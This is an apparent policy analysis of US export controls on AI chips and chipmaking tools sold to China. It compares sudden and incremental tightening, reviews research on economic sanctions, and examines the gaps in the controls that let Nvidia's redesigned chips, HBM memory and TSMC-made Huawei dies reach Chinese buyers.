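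Allen gave two examples, but only one concerns surprise. Months of warning about the HBM control gave Huawei time to build what he called a multi-year stockpile. The H800, however, was possible because officials had not foreseen that Nvidia could quickly turn the H100 into a slightly weaker chip that met the limits. A more sudden rule with the same thresholds would still have allowed it. BIS needed a better threshold, or a correction within weeks instead of a year.

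Imposing controls without warning also has drawbacks. When Schneider complained that the HBM control gave sellers about a month before it took effect, Patel pointed out that manufacturers held stocks of an older type of HBM that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted. Nvidia had been able to sell its restricted AI chips elsewhere during a shortage, but the memory makers could not do the same with their stocks. At the April hearing, Allen also acknowledged that using American law alone to stop allied companies selling chipmaking tools would be a heavy imposition on their governments, and could lead those companies to redesign their products without American parts.

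### Replacing one machine at a time

Welch and Schneider compare the controls to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, and say this is exactly what China wants as it builds up its own industry. A chip factory needs every one of its many types of machine. If engineers lose access to one type, they can put a Chinese replacement into a production line that otherwise works and trace any new fault to that machine. If they lose most types at once, they have to make many unproven machines work together.

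An invented example shows how much the timing could matter. Suppose a factory needs ten types of machine and holds enough spare machines of each type to last a year, and Chinese toolmakers can develop two types a year. If the United States bars two types a year, the spare machines last until the Chinese replacements are ready, and the factory can keep adding production lines. If the United States bars all ten types at once, the spare machines run out after a year, and the factory waits four more years for the last of the Chinese machines.

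Without the spares, the two policies would have the same effect, because the factory would lack at least two types of machine for all five years under either one. So in this example, the puzzle argument works only if Chinese companies also stockpile or start developing replacements before a ban arrives. The evidence suggests that they did both.

The example also assumes that Chinese toolmakers work at the same speed in either case. They might work faster after a complete cut-off, because every Chinese factory would have to buy from them and Beijing would have more reason to fund them. But they would also have fewer foreign machines to learn from than they had while sales continued. Allen told The Wire China that Chinese toolmakers had copied American, Japanese and some Dutch machines "millimeter for millimeter" and had tried to buy the same parts from American toolmakers' foreign suppliers.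 Some of those suppliers have exclusive contracts, as he understood the German optics company Zeiss to have with ASML, but many do not.

The main reply is that China was trying to replace foreign suppliers long before October 2022. Its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for chip production. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen (2025) treats April 2018 as the turning point, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Chinese leaders cited the episode to justify a push for self-reliance. In 2019, when no significant US export control applied to it, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time.

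Allen concludes that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want domestic equipment more, but he says this does not show that they got it sooner. He notes that China came to dominate solar cells and the machines for making them without any American export controls in place. He also cites a 2024 analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, in which the complexity of each part of the chip industry predicted China's progress better than the strength of the export controls did. That finding is hard to interpret because the United States put its strictest controls on some of the most complex technology, where progress would have been slow anyway.

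The early start of China's campaign weakens one part of the critics' case. If the alarm dates from 2018, the incremental rules of 2022 to 2024 cannot have caused most of it. But the early start also weakens the case for holding back in October 2022, and on this point the critics seem to have the better argument. Leaving tools out of the rule could not have reassured companies that had been preparing for a cut-off for three years, and it let them keep buying the machines they were preparing to lose.

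### What the record of other sanctions adds

Economists and political scientists have long debated whether governments should impose sanctions suddenly or gradually. The best-known advice comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases from the First World War to 2000 and includes a recommendation headed "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw". Its reasoning, which is close to Allen's, is that time lets the target find other suppliers, build new alliances and rally its own public.

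In their data, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national income, compared with 1.6 percent for failed ones. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. When the aim was to weaken another country's military power, the closest match to the chip controls, successes averaged 6.2 years and failures 11.7.

These figures measure how long sanctions lasted, not how quickly governments imposed them. A government could impose everything on the first day and still be waiting for results twenty years later. Long duration can also be a result of failure as well as a cause of it, because sanctions that work tend to end while those that fail continue. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that ambitious sanctions need to be quick and decisive but usually require allies, who take time to persuade. They doubt that there is an easy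 legal solution, because they think attempts to force cooperation by applying one country's law abroad seldom work.

Later statistical work has not settled the matter. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed an earlier version of the same data and found that most of the relationships behind the original study's recommendations were statistically insignificant. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, pooled 37 studies and found that swift sanctions are more likely to succeed. The analysis also measured swiftness by the length of the episode, however, and found that articles in leading journals contradicted one another. *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?* (2021), a review of 36 studies, found a large bias in the published results on duration.

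Individual cases give the critics better support. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025), a review by a Federal Reserve economist, argues that gradual escalation can make the sanctioning side look uncommitted while the target finds substitutes. It cites the League of Nations' 1935 sanctions on Italy, which left out oil, and the measures Western governments added against Russia between 2014 and 2022, which gave Moscow eight years to prepare its economy. *The Economics of Sanctions* (Itskhoki and Ribakova, 2024) likewise judges that a decisive, comprehensive approach probably works better than a piecemeal one. But Iacoviello also says that effectiveness depends less on breadth than on rigorous, coordinated enforcement, so a broad but badly enforced rule might achieve little.

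This research mostly concerns sanctions meant to change a government's behaviour, which the sanctioning government can lift once it gets what it wants. The chip controls demand no concession from Beijing, and Iacoviello notes that few people expect Washington to lift them whatever China does. Success rates from the sanctions literature are therefore of little use in judging them. The findings on how targets adapt are more useful, because the chip controls have to work faster than China adapts. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*, modelled a boycott of Iranian oil and found that the political pressure was significant only in the first two years, after which Iran's economy adjusted.

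The evidence on how threats of sanctions affect trade is mixed. In trade records covering 1960 to 2009, threats of sanctions went with more trade between the two countries, possibly because of stockpiling, while sanctions in force went with less. Russia's experience after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 was different. Western governments imposed most of their trade sanctions within two months and promised more if the war continued. Using Russian customs records, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Threat of Sanctions* that imports of the goods sanctioned later fell many months before those sanctions applied.

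Russia's imports also fell for goods that seemed at risk but that the exporting country never sanctioned. By the paper's estimate, the escalation after April 2022 cost Russia almost $36 billion of imports by the end of 2023, or about six weeks' worth, and two-thirds of the loss came from goods that were only under threat. This is the opposite of what the stockpiling argument implies. But Russian buyers did adapt early in another way, by getting more of the threatened goods through countries friendly to Moscow before the sanctions took effect.

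The sellers' incentives may explain why threats worked differently in the two cases. Exporters to Russia in 2022 were dealing with a country at war and newly under sweeping sanctions, and many had good reason to leave early. American chip and tool companies were selling to one of their largest markets, under rules that still allowed many of the sales. They also had little to fear from BIS penalties. CSIS reported in December 2024 that the largest administrative penalty in the bureau's history was $300 million, while China's market for AI chips was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

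## Why do others defend tightening in steps?

Some people who want the controls to succeed think Washington was right to widen them gradually. One of them, former Biden White House official Peter Harrell, testified in May 2024 to a commission that advises Congress on China. His testimony, *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (Harrell, 2024), called the move from controls on single companies to country-wide controls in 2022, and the further widening in 2023, "a strength, not a weakness".

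### Learning from a narrow start

Harrell expects almost any export control to need regular revision, because buyers look for ways around it. A government that begins with a fairly narrow rule can see which parts work and then close the gaps. It is also less likely to cause unforeseen damage, which he considers a serious risk with an economy as large as China's.

In Harrell's account, the United States began learning before October 2022. Controls on named companies such as Huawei and SMIC had become harder to enforce, and the country-wide rule of 2022 built on that experience. He also expected future campaigns against other Chinese technologies to need country-wide controls, so the lesson is to start with broader controls next time.

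Thea Kendler defends the updates on similar grounds. She told The Wire China that deciding what to control was "a fraught process" and that officials had to keep revising the rules because their information kept changing.

Companies' questions about the 2022 rule support her. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the American industry's revenue, asked whether a workshop that makes photomasks in a separate building counts as part of a chip factory. It also asked whether the seller of an American part needs a licence if the part helps to make one foreign product, which helps to make another, which ends up in an advanced Chinese factory. A much longer list of tools and parts would probably have raised more such questions at once.

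The association wanted BIS to ask these questions before acting. Until recent years, it said, BIS had usually published a draft and taken comments before imposing its own new controls, but in 2022 BIS consulted its advisory committees only briefly. Publishing a draft would have improved the rule, but Chinese buyers would also have learned what to stockpile.

BIS also learned by loosening its controls. The October rule affected four factories in China owned by multinational companies, and by January 2023 BIS had reportedly given them one-year licences to carry on as before. So officials can start with a broad rule and correct it by adding exceptions. Whether it is safer to start broad or narrow depends on which mistakes last longer. A machine sold to a Chinese factory stays there after BIS closes the gap in its rules, but a foreign manufacturer that has redesigned its products to avoid American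 parts may not switch back when BIS relaxes a rule.

The association worried mainly that foreign companies were redesigning their products to avoid American parts that no rule covered, because they could not follow the rules or feared the next one. The rules were hard to follow partly because they were narrow, though. Most chipmaking tools needed a licence only if they were going to an advanced factory, and sellers of ordinary parts often could not tell where their goods would end up. The association asked BIS to publish a list of those factories. A country-wide control on the same parts would have stopped more sales, but it would have been easier to follow.

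Learning from a rule also requires someone to measure its effects and act on the results. Harrell wanted Congress to give BIS a unit of economists like the one the Treasury's sanctions office had set up in 2023. Even when officials found a gap, they did not always close it quickly. Agencies spent months of 2023 arguing over a new threshold in response to the A800. According to one person who spoke to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, until the other agencies and the White House refused. Much of that delay came from disagreement over how much to sell, which starting with a narrow rule does not resolve.

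### Chip sales and research spending

The chip industry argues for narrow controls because foreign sales help fund its research. American chip companies make more than 80 percent of their sales abroad, and the Semiconductor Industry Association put China's share of their revenue at 36 percent in 2021. They spend a large part of that revenue developing the next generation of chips. If Washington stops them selling a product that foreign companies can still supply, the association argued, China gets the product anyway and the foreign companies earn the revenue that would have funded American research.

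The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes broad controls on chip sales, has estimated how much less American chip companies would spend on research if they lost sales in China. Its *Decoupling Risks* (2025) starts from 2024, when the companies sold about $77 billion of chips in China and spent 17.7 percent of their worldwide revenue on research. It then removes part or all of the Chinese sales and assumes the companies would spend the same percentage of their remaining revenue on research.

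| Share of China sales lost | Sales lost in first year | Research spending lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (Entity List controls) | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| 25 percent | $19 billion | $3 billion |
| 50 percent | $38 billion | $7 billion |
| All | $77 billion | $14 billion |

The total research budget was $56 billion, so a complete break would cost about a quarter of it. But the model assumes that companies find no other buyers for the chips and that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign firms from taking over the sales. The last row also includes chips for cars and phones, which none of the 2021 plans would have cut off completely.

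A broad rule on AI computing in 2022 would have put much less chip revenue at risk. The sales Nvidia had reported at risk came to about $1.6 billion a year. At ITIF's percentage, they would have funded about $280 million of research, or half a percent of the industry's 2024 research spending. A ban on most chipmaking tools in 2022 would have cost Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research far more relative to their size, because China was also the largest market for that equipment. ITIF's model does not count equipment.

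Economists have found that earlier controls hurt the companies they restricted. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, tracked American suppliers after BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or a similar list. The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with similar firms, although their capital spending did not fall significantly. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, found that firms affected by the 2014 restrictions on Russia also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries.

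These results count against broad controls, because the damage spread beyond the restricted goods. They also weaken the idea that narrow controls spare industry. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers were more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, apparently because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. The suppliers showed no sign of replacing them with customers elsewhere within three years.

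Research spending did not fall after the October 2022 controls. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares and identified those affected by the controls from what managers told investors. Comparing the two years before and after the rule, it found that affected companies raised research spending by 68 percent on average, and the others by 27 percent. After the Huawei listing in 2019, both groups had raised it by about 30 percent.

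The AI boom probably explains much of the difference, as CSIS acknowledges. The companies that BIS restricted were the ones selling to AI data centres, so their revenue soared just as the rule arrived. The study therefore cannot show what they would have spent without controls, but it does show that the controls did not leave them short of research money, which was the industry's main fear.

Defenders of incremental tightening could reply that research held up because officials let companies keep selling so much to China. That is plausible for toolmakers but less convincing for Nvidia. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent, according to The Wire China. Nvidia could probably also have sold many of those chips elsewhere during the shortage.

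Before 2018, American companies could sell China a wide range of chip products and services. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that these sales brought the companies revenue but also helped China develop competitive capabilities. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* partly agrees. It opposes broad limits on chip sales but argues that Washington should keep its joint limits with allies on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

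### What companies could plan for

Chip companies plan years ahead, and in January 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association said that uncertainty about future controls was at an all-time high. It asked BIS to explain its medium- and long-term plans, or at least its general aims, and to say whether the thresholds would stay fixed as chips improved. It also asked for a licence lasting at least two years for the four multinational factories in China, since a one-year licence left suppliers unsure about the next one.

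Small, regular changes could in principle be easier to plan for than one large shock. For a while BIS issued a major rule about once a year, but it then issued three in six weeks.

But companies could not tell what the next rule would contain. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fit the 2022 limits, and the 2023 rule blocked both. It then designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits, and in April 2025 the Trump administration blocked that too. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss. In July the administration reversed its decision, and in August it began issuing licences after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. ITIF uses the H20 as an argument against strict controls, but incremental tightening caused much of the harm. If BIS had set the final limits in 2022, Nvidia would have had no reason to design a chip to fit the interim ones.

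The Entity List also became less predictable. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* counts an average of 50 Chinese additions a year from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024.

ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* concludes that the industry has "no predictable policy to plan against". It blames the Biden administration for repeatedly widening the controls and the Trump administration for not deciding how wide they should be. ITIF would ban sales to listed organisations that threaten national security and let other Chinese companies order new chips after a fixed wait, such as six or twelve months. It therefore favours a narrow rule but opposes widening it in steps. Companies could plan around a fixed wait, but it would let China buy better chips with each new generation, the approach Sullivan abandoned in September 2022.

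A 2026 article on the legal website Lawfare argues that the rules swing between strict and lax because of what they cost American companies. Export controls now cost the companies that the United States relies on for its technological lead billions of dollars, it says, and politicians do not want to hurt them too much. If so, a broader rule would have faced at least as much pressure, and probably more. The decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule suggests this.

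Companies also want notice, and the association asked BIS to delay the effect of future rules so that exporters could study them. Harrell, by contrast, told the commission that the United States and its allies should keep the time between signalling a control and enforcing it as short as possible. He cited Huawei's stockpiling before the 2020 restrictions and Chinese chipmakers' rush to buy tools in 2023 before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect. He noted that the 2022 controls on Russia generally came into force much faster.

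Harrell thinks BIS could have widened its controls in steps and still enforced each step immediately. That would have addressed some of Allen's criticism but given companies less of the predictability they wanted.

Comprehensive upfront rules would still have given Chinese buyers some warning of further controls. Harrell himself says the United States should "expect to regularly update and expand" its controls, and a Chinese buyer who believes him has good reason to stock up now, even if BIS never announces a date. Harrell replies, as others do, that stockpiles run down, but this is less true of long-lasting machines.

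### Keeping something in reserve

A government that has already cut off everything it can has nothing further to threaten. Incremental tightening preserves some of the leverage that Treasury officials wanted to keep in 2021.

In May 2025, after China suspended exports of rare earths and related magnets, the Trump administration restricted exports of the software that engineers use to design chips. It lifted the restrictions in July, once Beijing had agreed to resume some rare-earth sales. Washington could bargain this way only because American companies were still selling the software to China.

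That success had a downside. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had always insisted its export controls protected national security and were not, as China claimed, economic leverage. Trading the controls away makes that harder for allies to believe, and the United States needs allies to adopt similar rules.

Harrell also doubts that controls held in reserve would prevent a war. The threat of sanctions and export controls did not stop Vladimir Putin from invading Ukraine, and Harrell fears that Xi Jinping would likewise accept them in order to take Taiwan. He thinks such threats could still influence China on less important issues.

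A comprehensive upfront control on AI computing would also have left the United States with leverage. Officials could have offered to lift parts of it, as they offered to lift the software restrictions. Harrell lists other technologies that Washington should study for possible controls, including quantum computing, sensors, robotics and aerospace. A threat to withhold a product also loses force as the buyer stockpiles it or learns to make it, so products left uncontrolled in 2022 to preserve leverage might have provided less of it by 2025.

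### When strict controls help the rival

Some defenders of narrower controls worry that a very strict rule would speed up the growth of China's chip industry instead of slowing it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the AI Diffusion Rule, told The Wire China that tighter restrictions create "potential market vacuums" that Chinese companies could in theory fill.

Jiho Yoon and colleagues studied this problem in 2026 using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. As Ansari (2026) summarises their result in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation and controls that are too lenient allow evasion to continue, so the best level of strictness lies in between.

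A much simpler, invented example shows when that can happen. Suppose a country imports 100 units of computing power a year and a control blocks a share *s* of them. Its own industry makes *c* × *s*² units, because each further cut gives its companies more reason to buy from domestic suppliers. The country then has 100 × (1 − *s*) + *c* × *s*² units. The table compares a weak domestic industry (*c* = 40) with a strong one (*c* = 80).

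| Share of imports blocked | Total with weak industry | Total with strong industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 25 percent | 77.5 | 80 |
| 50 percent | 60 | 70 |
| 75 percent | 47.5 | 70 |
| All | 40 | 80 |

If the target country's chip industry is weak, each tightening leaves the country with less computing power, so a full ban works best. If the industry is strong, banning about 60 percent of imports works best, because blocking the rest would add more domestic production than it removes in imports. In this example, the best policy changes from a full ban to a partial one when *c*, the strength of the industry, passes 50. Above 100, a full ban would leave the country with more computing power than free trade.

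The argument for moderation therefore depends on how much China could produce for itself, which varies by product. Chinese production of AI chips responded weakly to the controls for at least the first few years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. The response was probably stronger for simpler chipmaking tools.

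Game theory does not always favour moderation. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, uses Stackelberg models, in which one side moves first and the other responds. It also treats strictness as a matter of degree, but emphasises that America's current advantage in chips forces China into difficult trade-offs. The disagreement seems to be partly about how good China's alternatives are.

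Some direct evidence suggests that controls encourage research. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. They compared goods on the restricted list with goods that officials had narrowly left off it. Chinese companies that lost access imported much less of the restricted goods but increased research spending by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent.

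More patents do not necessarily mean that the companies could replace what they had lost, and Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that the Entity List significantly reduced the revenue, employment and assets of the firms on it. The 2007 rule was narrow, so its results suggest that even a limited control can push Chinese companies to innovate, which weakens the case for starting narrow to avoid provoking them.

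The models also compare levels of strictness, while the dispute over the chip controls is largely about how quickly to reach a given level. They support ITIF's proposal for a limited rule that stays limited more than a limited rule that everyone expects to be tightened. In the example with the strong industry, suppose the control blocks half of imports, but companies expect a full ban and already produce as much as they would under one. The country then has 50 imported units and 80 of its own, or 130 in total, compared with 100 under no control, 80 under a full ban and 70 under a permanent half ban.

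Real companies take years to build up production and rarely fully prepare for a ban that may never come, so the example exaggerates the effect. But some Chinese companies, including YMTC, did prepare for controls that did not yet apply to them.

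## How did the gaps left for chips and memory play out?

China kept adding to its AI computing power after October 2022 through four gaps in the American rules. Nvidia sold it chips redesigned to fit under the limits, and Samsung and other companies sold it high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made processors that ended up with Huawei, and data centres in other countries rented chips to Chinese companies that could not buy them.

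CSIS sorts such gaps into technical blind spots, lawful redesign just under a threshold, and illegal evasion. Whether officials overlooked a gap or knowingly left it open matters more to the debate over comprehensive upfront controls. Officials writing a broader rule in 2022 might have made the same oversights, but they could have closed the gaps they knew about.

### Chips built to fit the limits

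The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have drawn its 2022 limits around one product, Nvidia's A100. The chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is above the limit of 4,800. It exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, which was exactly the limit for that speed.

Nvidia could escape the rule by lowering either of the two numbers, and it lowered the connection speed. CSIS puts that speed at 400 gigabytes a second for the A800, the Chinese version of the A100, and 300 for the H800, the Chinese version of the newer H100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese chips as otherwise basically identical to the originals. The only other cut was to the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers,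 which matter more for scientific simulation than for AI.

CSIS also blames chips whose connection speed the buyer could raise after the sale. But Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) reports that the 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted speed, so selling an adjustable chip would have broken it. The lawful gap was for chips that Nvidia had permanently slowed.

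Slow connections make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but engineers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and wrote software that made up for the slower links. In October 2023, BIS acknowledged that chips under the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI", Export Compliance Daily reported.

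This gap was an error. BIS could have stopped both the A800 and the H800 by keeping the 4,800 limit and dropping the connection-speed condition, without having to foresee ChatGPT. The condition was probably meant to spare gaming cards, since Nvidia's best one in late 2022 had a TPP above 5,000 and a limit on computing power alone would have covered it. But in 2023 BIS created a licence exception for some less sensitive chips, which required sellers to notify it first, and it could have done this a year earlier.

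The gap stayed open for about a year. In November 2023, Tencent said it already had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its AI model, Hunyuan.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed test with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needs a licence for China if it meets any one of these conditions:

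- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more;
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density figure stops designers from evading the TPP limit by dividing a chip into pieces. If a company cut an A100 into three chips with a TPP of 1,664 each, all three would be below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could put them back together in one package. But each piece would keep the A100's density of about 6.0, so the second condition covers them.

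The table applies both sets of limits to Nvidia's published specifications, with CSIS's figures for the connection speeds of the A800 and H800.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Connection speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free to sell | Controlled |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
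| H800 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 300 | Free to sell | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free to sell | Free to sell |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits, with a TPP 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is low because Nvidia kept the H100's large piece of silicon, 814 square millimetres, and cut the computing power by 85 percent. With the same computing power, a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit of 3.2.

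The 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed. The H20's memory supplies about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Training a model depends heavily on computing power, but running a finished model to answer users' questions depends more on memory speed. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them.

Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in late April 2025, more than eleven times the $400 million a quarter that it had told investors in August 2022 was at risk.

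The H20 gap was mostly deliberate. Officials argued for months in 2023 about how powerful a chip to allow, and they chose a limit that left room for chips below it, knowing that Nvidia would design up to any limit. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Washington did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, 16 months later. Officials may have overlooked the chip's memory, since the 2023 rule limited neither memory speed nor connection speed, and the 2025 restriction covered any chip that matched the H20 in either.

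The Trump administration reversed the restriction after about three months. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told The Wire China that the reversal gave China "a bridge" between its present shortage of chips and its goal of making its own.

### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect, and its terms still applied in early December 2026:

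- BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, meets both conditions.
- An exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and must list any remote users in China and seven other places.
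- The chips have to leave from the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese-owned buyers outside China.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how these changes affected the gap between the best chips Nvidia could sell at home and in China. Nvidia's strongest chip of 2025, the B300, had 3.54 times the TPP of the H800, the best chip the 2022 rule would have allowed. Under the later limits, the best exportable chip was the H20, and the ratio was 23.6. Once the H200 could be exported, the ratio fell back to 3.54, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800.

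The new policy was looser than the 2022 rule in that the H200 doesn't have the H800's slow connections. But it was stricter about sales, because Nvidia could sell H800s without a licence and needs one for every H200, within a quota. The comparison also leaves out Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which have since widened the gap.

Beijing then discouraged purchases that Washington had stopped blocking. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, because the buyers held back after guidance from their government. Officials in Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips, and reportedly feared that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

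Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China and did not explain why. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, still argued for sales in December, telling lawmakers that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei and others an opening, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

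A president deliberately opened the H200 gap for trade and industrial reasons, and he could have opened the same gap in a broad rule written in 2022.

### Memory

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has estimated that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to CSIS. Only three companies make it in volume. In 2023 SK Hynix of South Korea had 53 percent of the market, Samsung 38 percent and the American company Micron 9 percent.

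Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule controlled HBM for China as a whole. BIS restricted finished chips that contained it, but a Chinese company with its own processor could buy the memory separately. Huawei, the main company in that position, bought most of the HBM for its Ascend AI chips from Samsung.

CSIS says Chinese firms acquired "massive volumes" of memory but gives no number. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. If Huawei made only 200,000 of these chips a year, the most that American officials thought it could make in 2025, the stockpile would last about eight years. It will run out much sooner if production grows as Huawei plans. Neither Huawei nor Samsung has confirmed the estimate.

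The heavy stockpiling began in early August 2024, just after news of a possible ban broke, so Huawei probably bought much of its stock in the four months before BIS acted. That makes the delay a bigger failure than the original omission. BIS had applied its 2022 chip controls within two weeks of publishing them, and a control on HBM in August 2024 could have blocked a good part of those 13 million stacks.

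It is less clear why BIS initially left out HBM. CSIS attributes the omission to a technical blind spot, saying officials had concentrated on computing power and underestimated the importance of memory. But HBM was hardly obscure. Manufacturers had sold it since 2015, and both of the Nvidia chips that BIS targeted in 2022 used it.

A better defence of the memory gap in 2022 is that the memory was useless without an advanced processor, and officials expected the rest of the rule to stop China from getting or making those processors in quantity. That defence had failed by October 2023, when BIS issued its second set of rules, because a month earlier Huawei had released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. BIS now had evidence that China could make advanced processors, but it still put no country-wide control on the memory needed to turn them into AI chips.

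The December 2024 control is based on memory bandwidth density, which is a memory stack's speed in gigabytes a second divided by its area in square millimetres. Stacks above 2 are on the control list, but sellers may still ship those up to 3.3 on strict conditions. One analyst reckons that the 3.3 limit lets through HBM2, which dates from 2016, and stops everything newer. The seller has to deliver HBM2 directly to the user, who may not use it for AI. Officials told CSIS that they deliberately left this smaller gap, which keeps HBM2 available on these terms.

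BIS left another gap open for four months. The control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out. From December 2024 until the April 2025 restriction, a Chinese company could buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM3 inside, even though it could not buy a stack of HBM3 from Samsung.

### Huawei's processors from TSMC

The third gap did not depend on any threshold. Since 2020 the foreign direct product rule had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but in October 2024 researchers took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made the main computing die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations.

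TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own and passed them to Huawei, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty and has stopped supplying other customers it had similar doubts about.

Huawei builds each 910C from two dies, so three million TSMC dies could make up to 1.5 million chips before assembly losses. Those chips would need 12 million stacks of HBM, close to the 13 million that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei had stored. TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory were far more useful to Huawei together than apart, so an effective control on either would have limited what Huawei could do with the other.

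Diverting the dies was evasion, since Huawei was already under a ban. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had expected this kind of trouble and still left manufacturers to do the checking and rely on their customers' word. In October 2022 it required Chinese companies to get a licence before sending the designs of controlled chips to factories abroad, explaining that chips designed in China had a history of diversion to military use. It then suggested that companies "consider obtaining proof" of where the chips would end up, such as a certificate from the customer, but a customer willing to lie about whose chip it was ordering could also lie on a certificate.

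In January 2025, BIS replaced that trust with a presumption. A manufacturer must now treat an advanced processor as a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved its designer, the designer meets BIS's criteria for authorised designers, or there is evidence that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The transistor limit is somewhat higher for chips without HBM.

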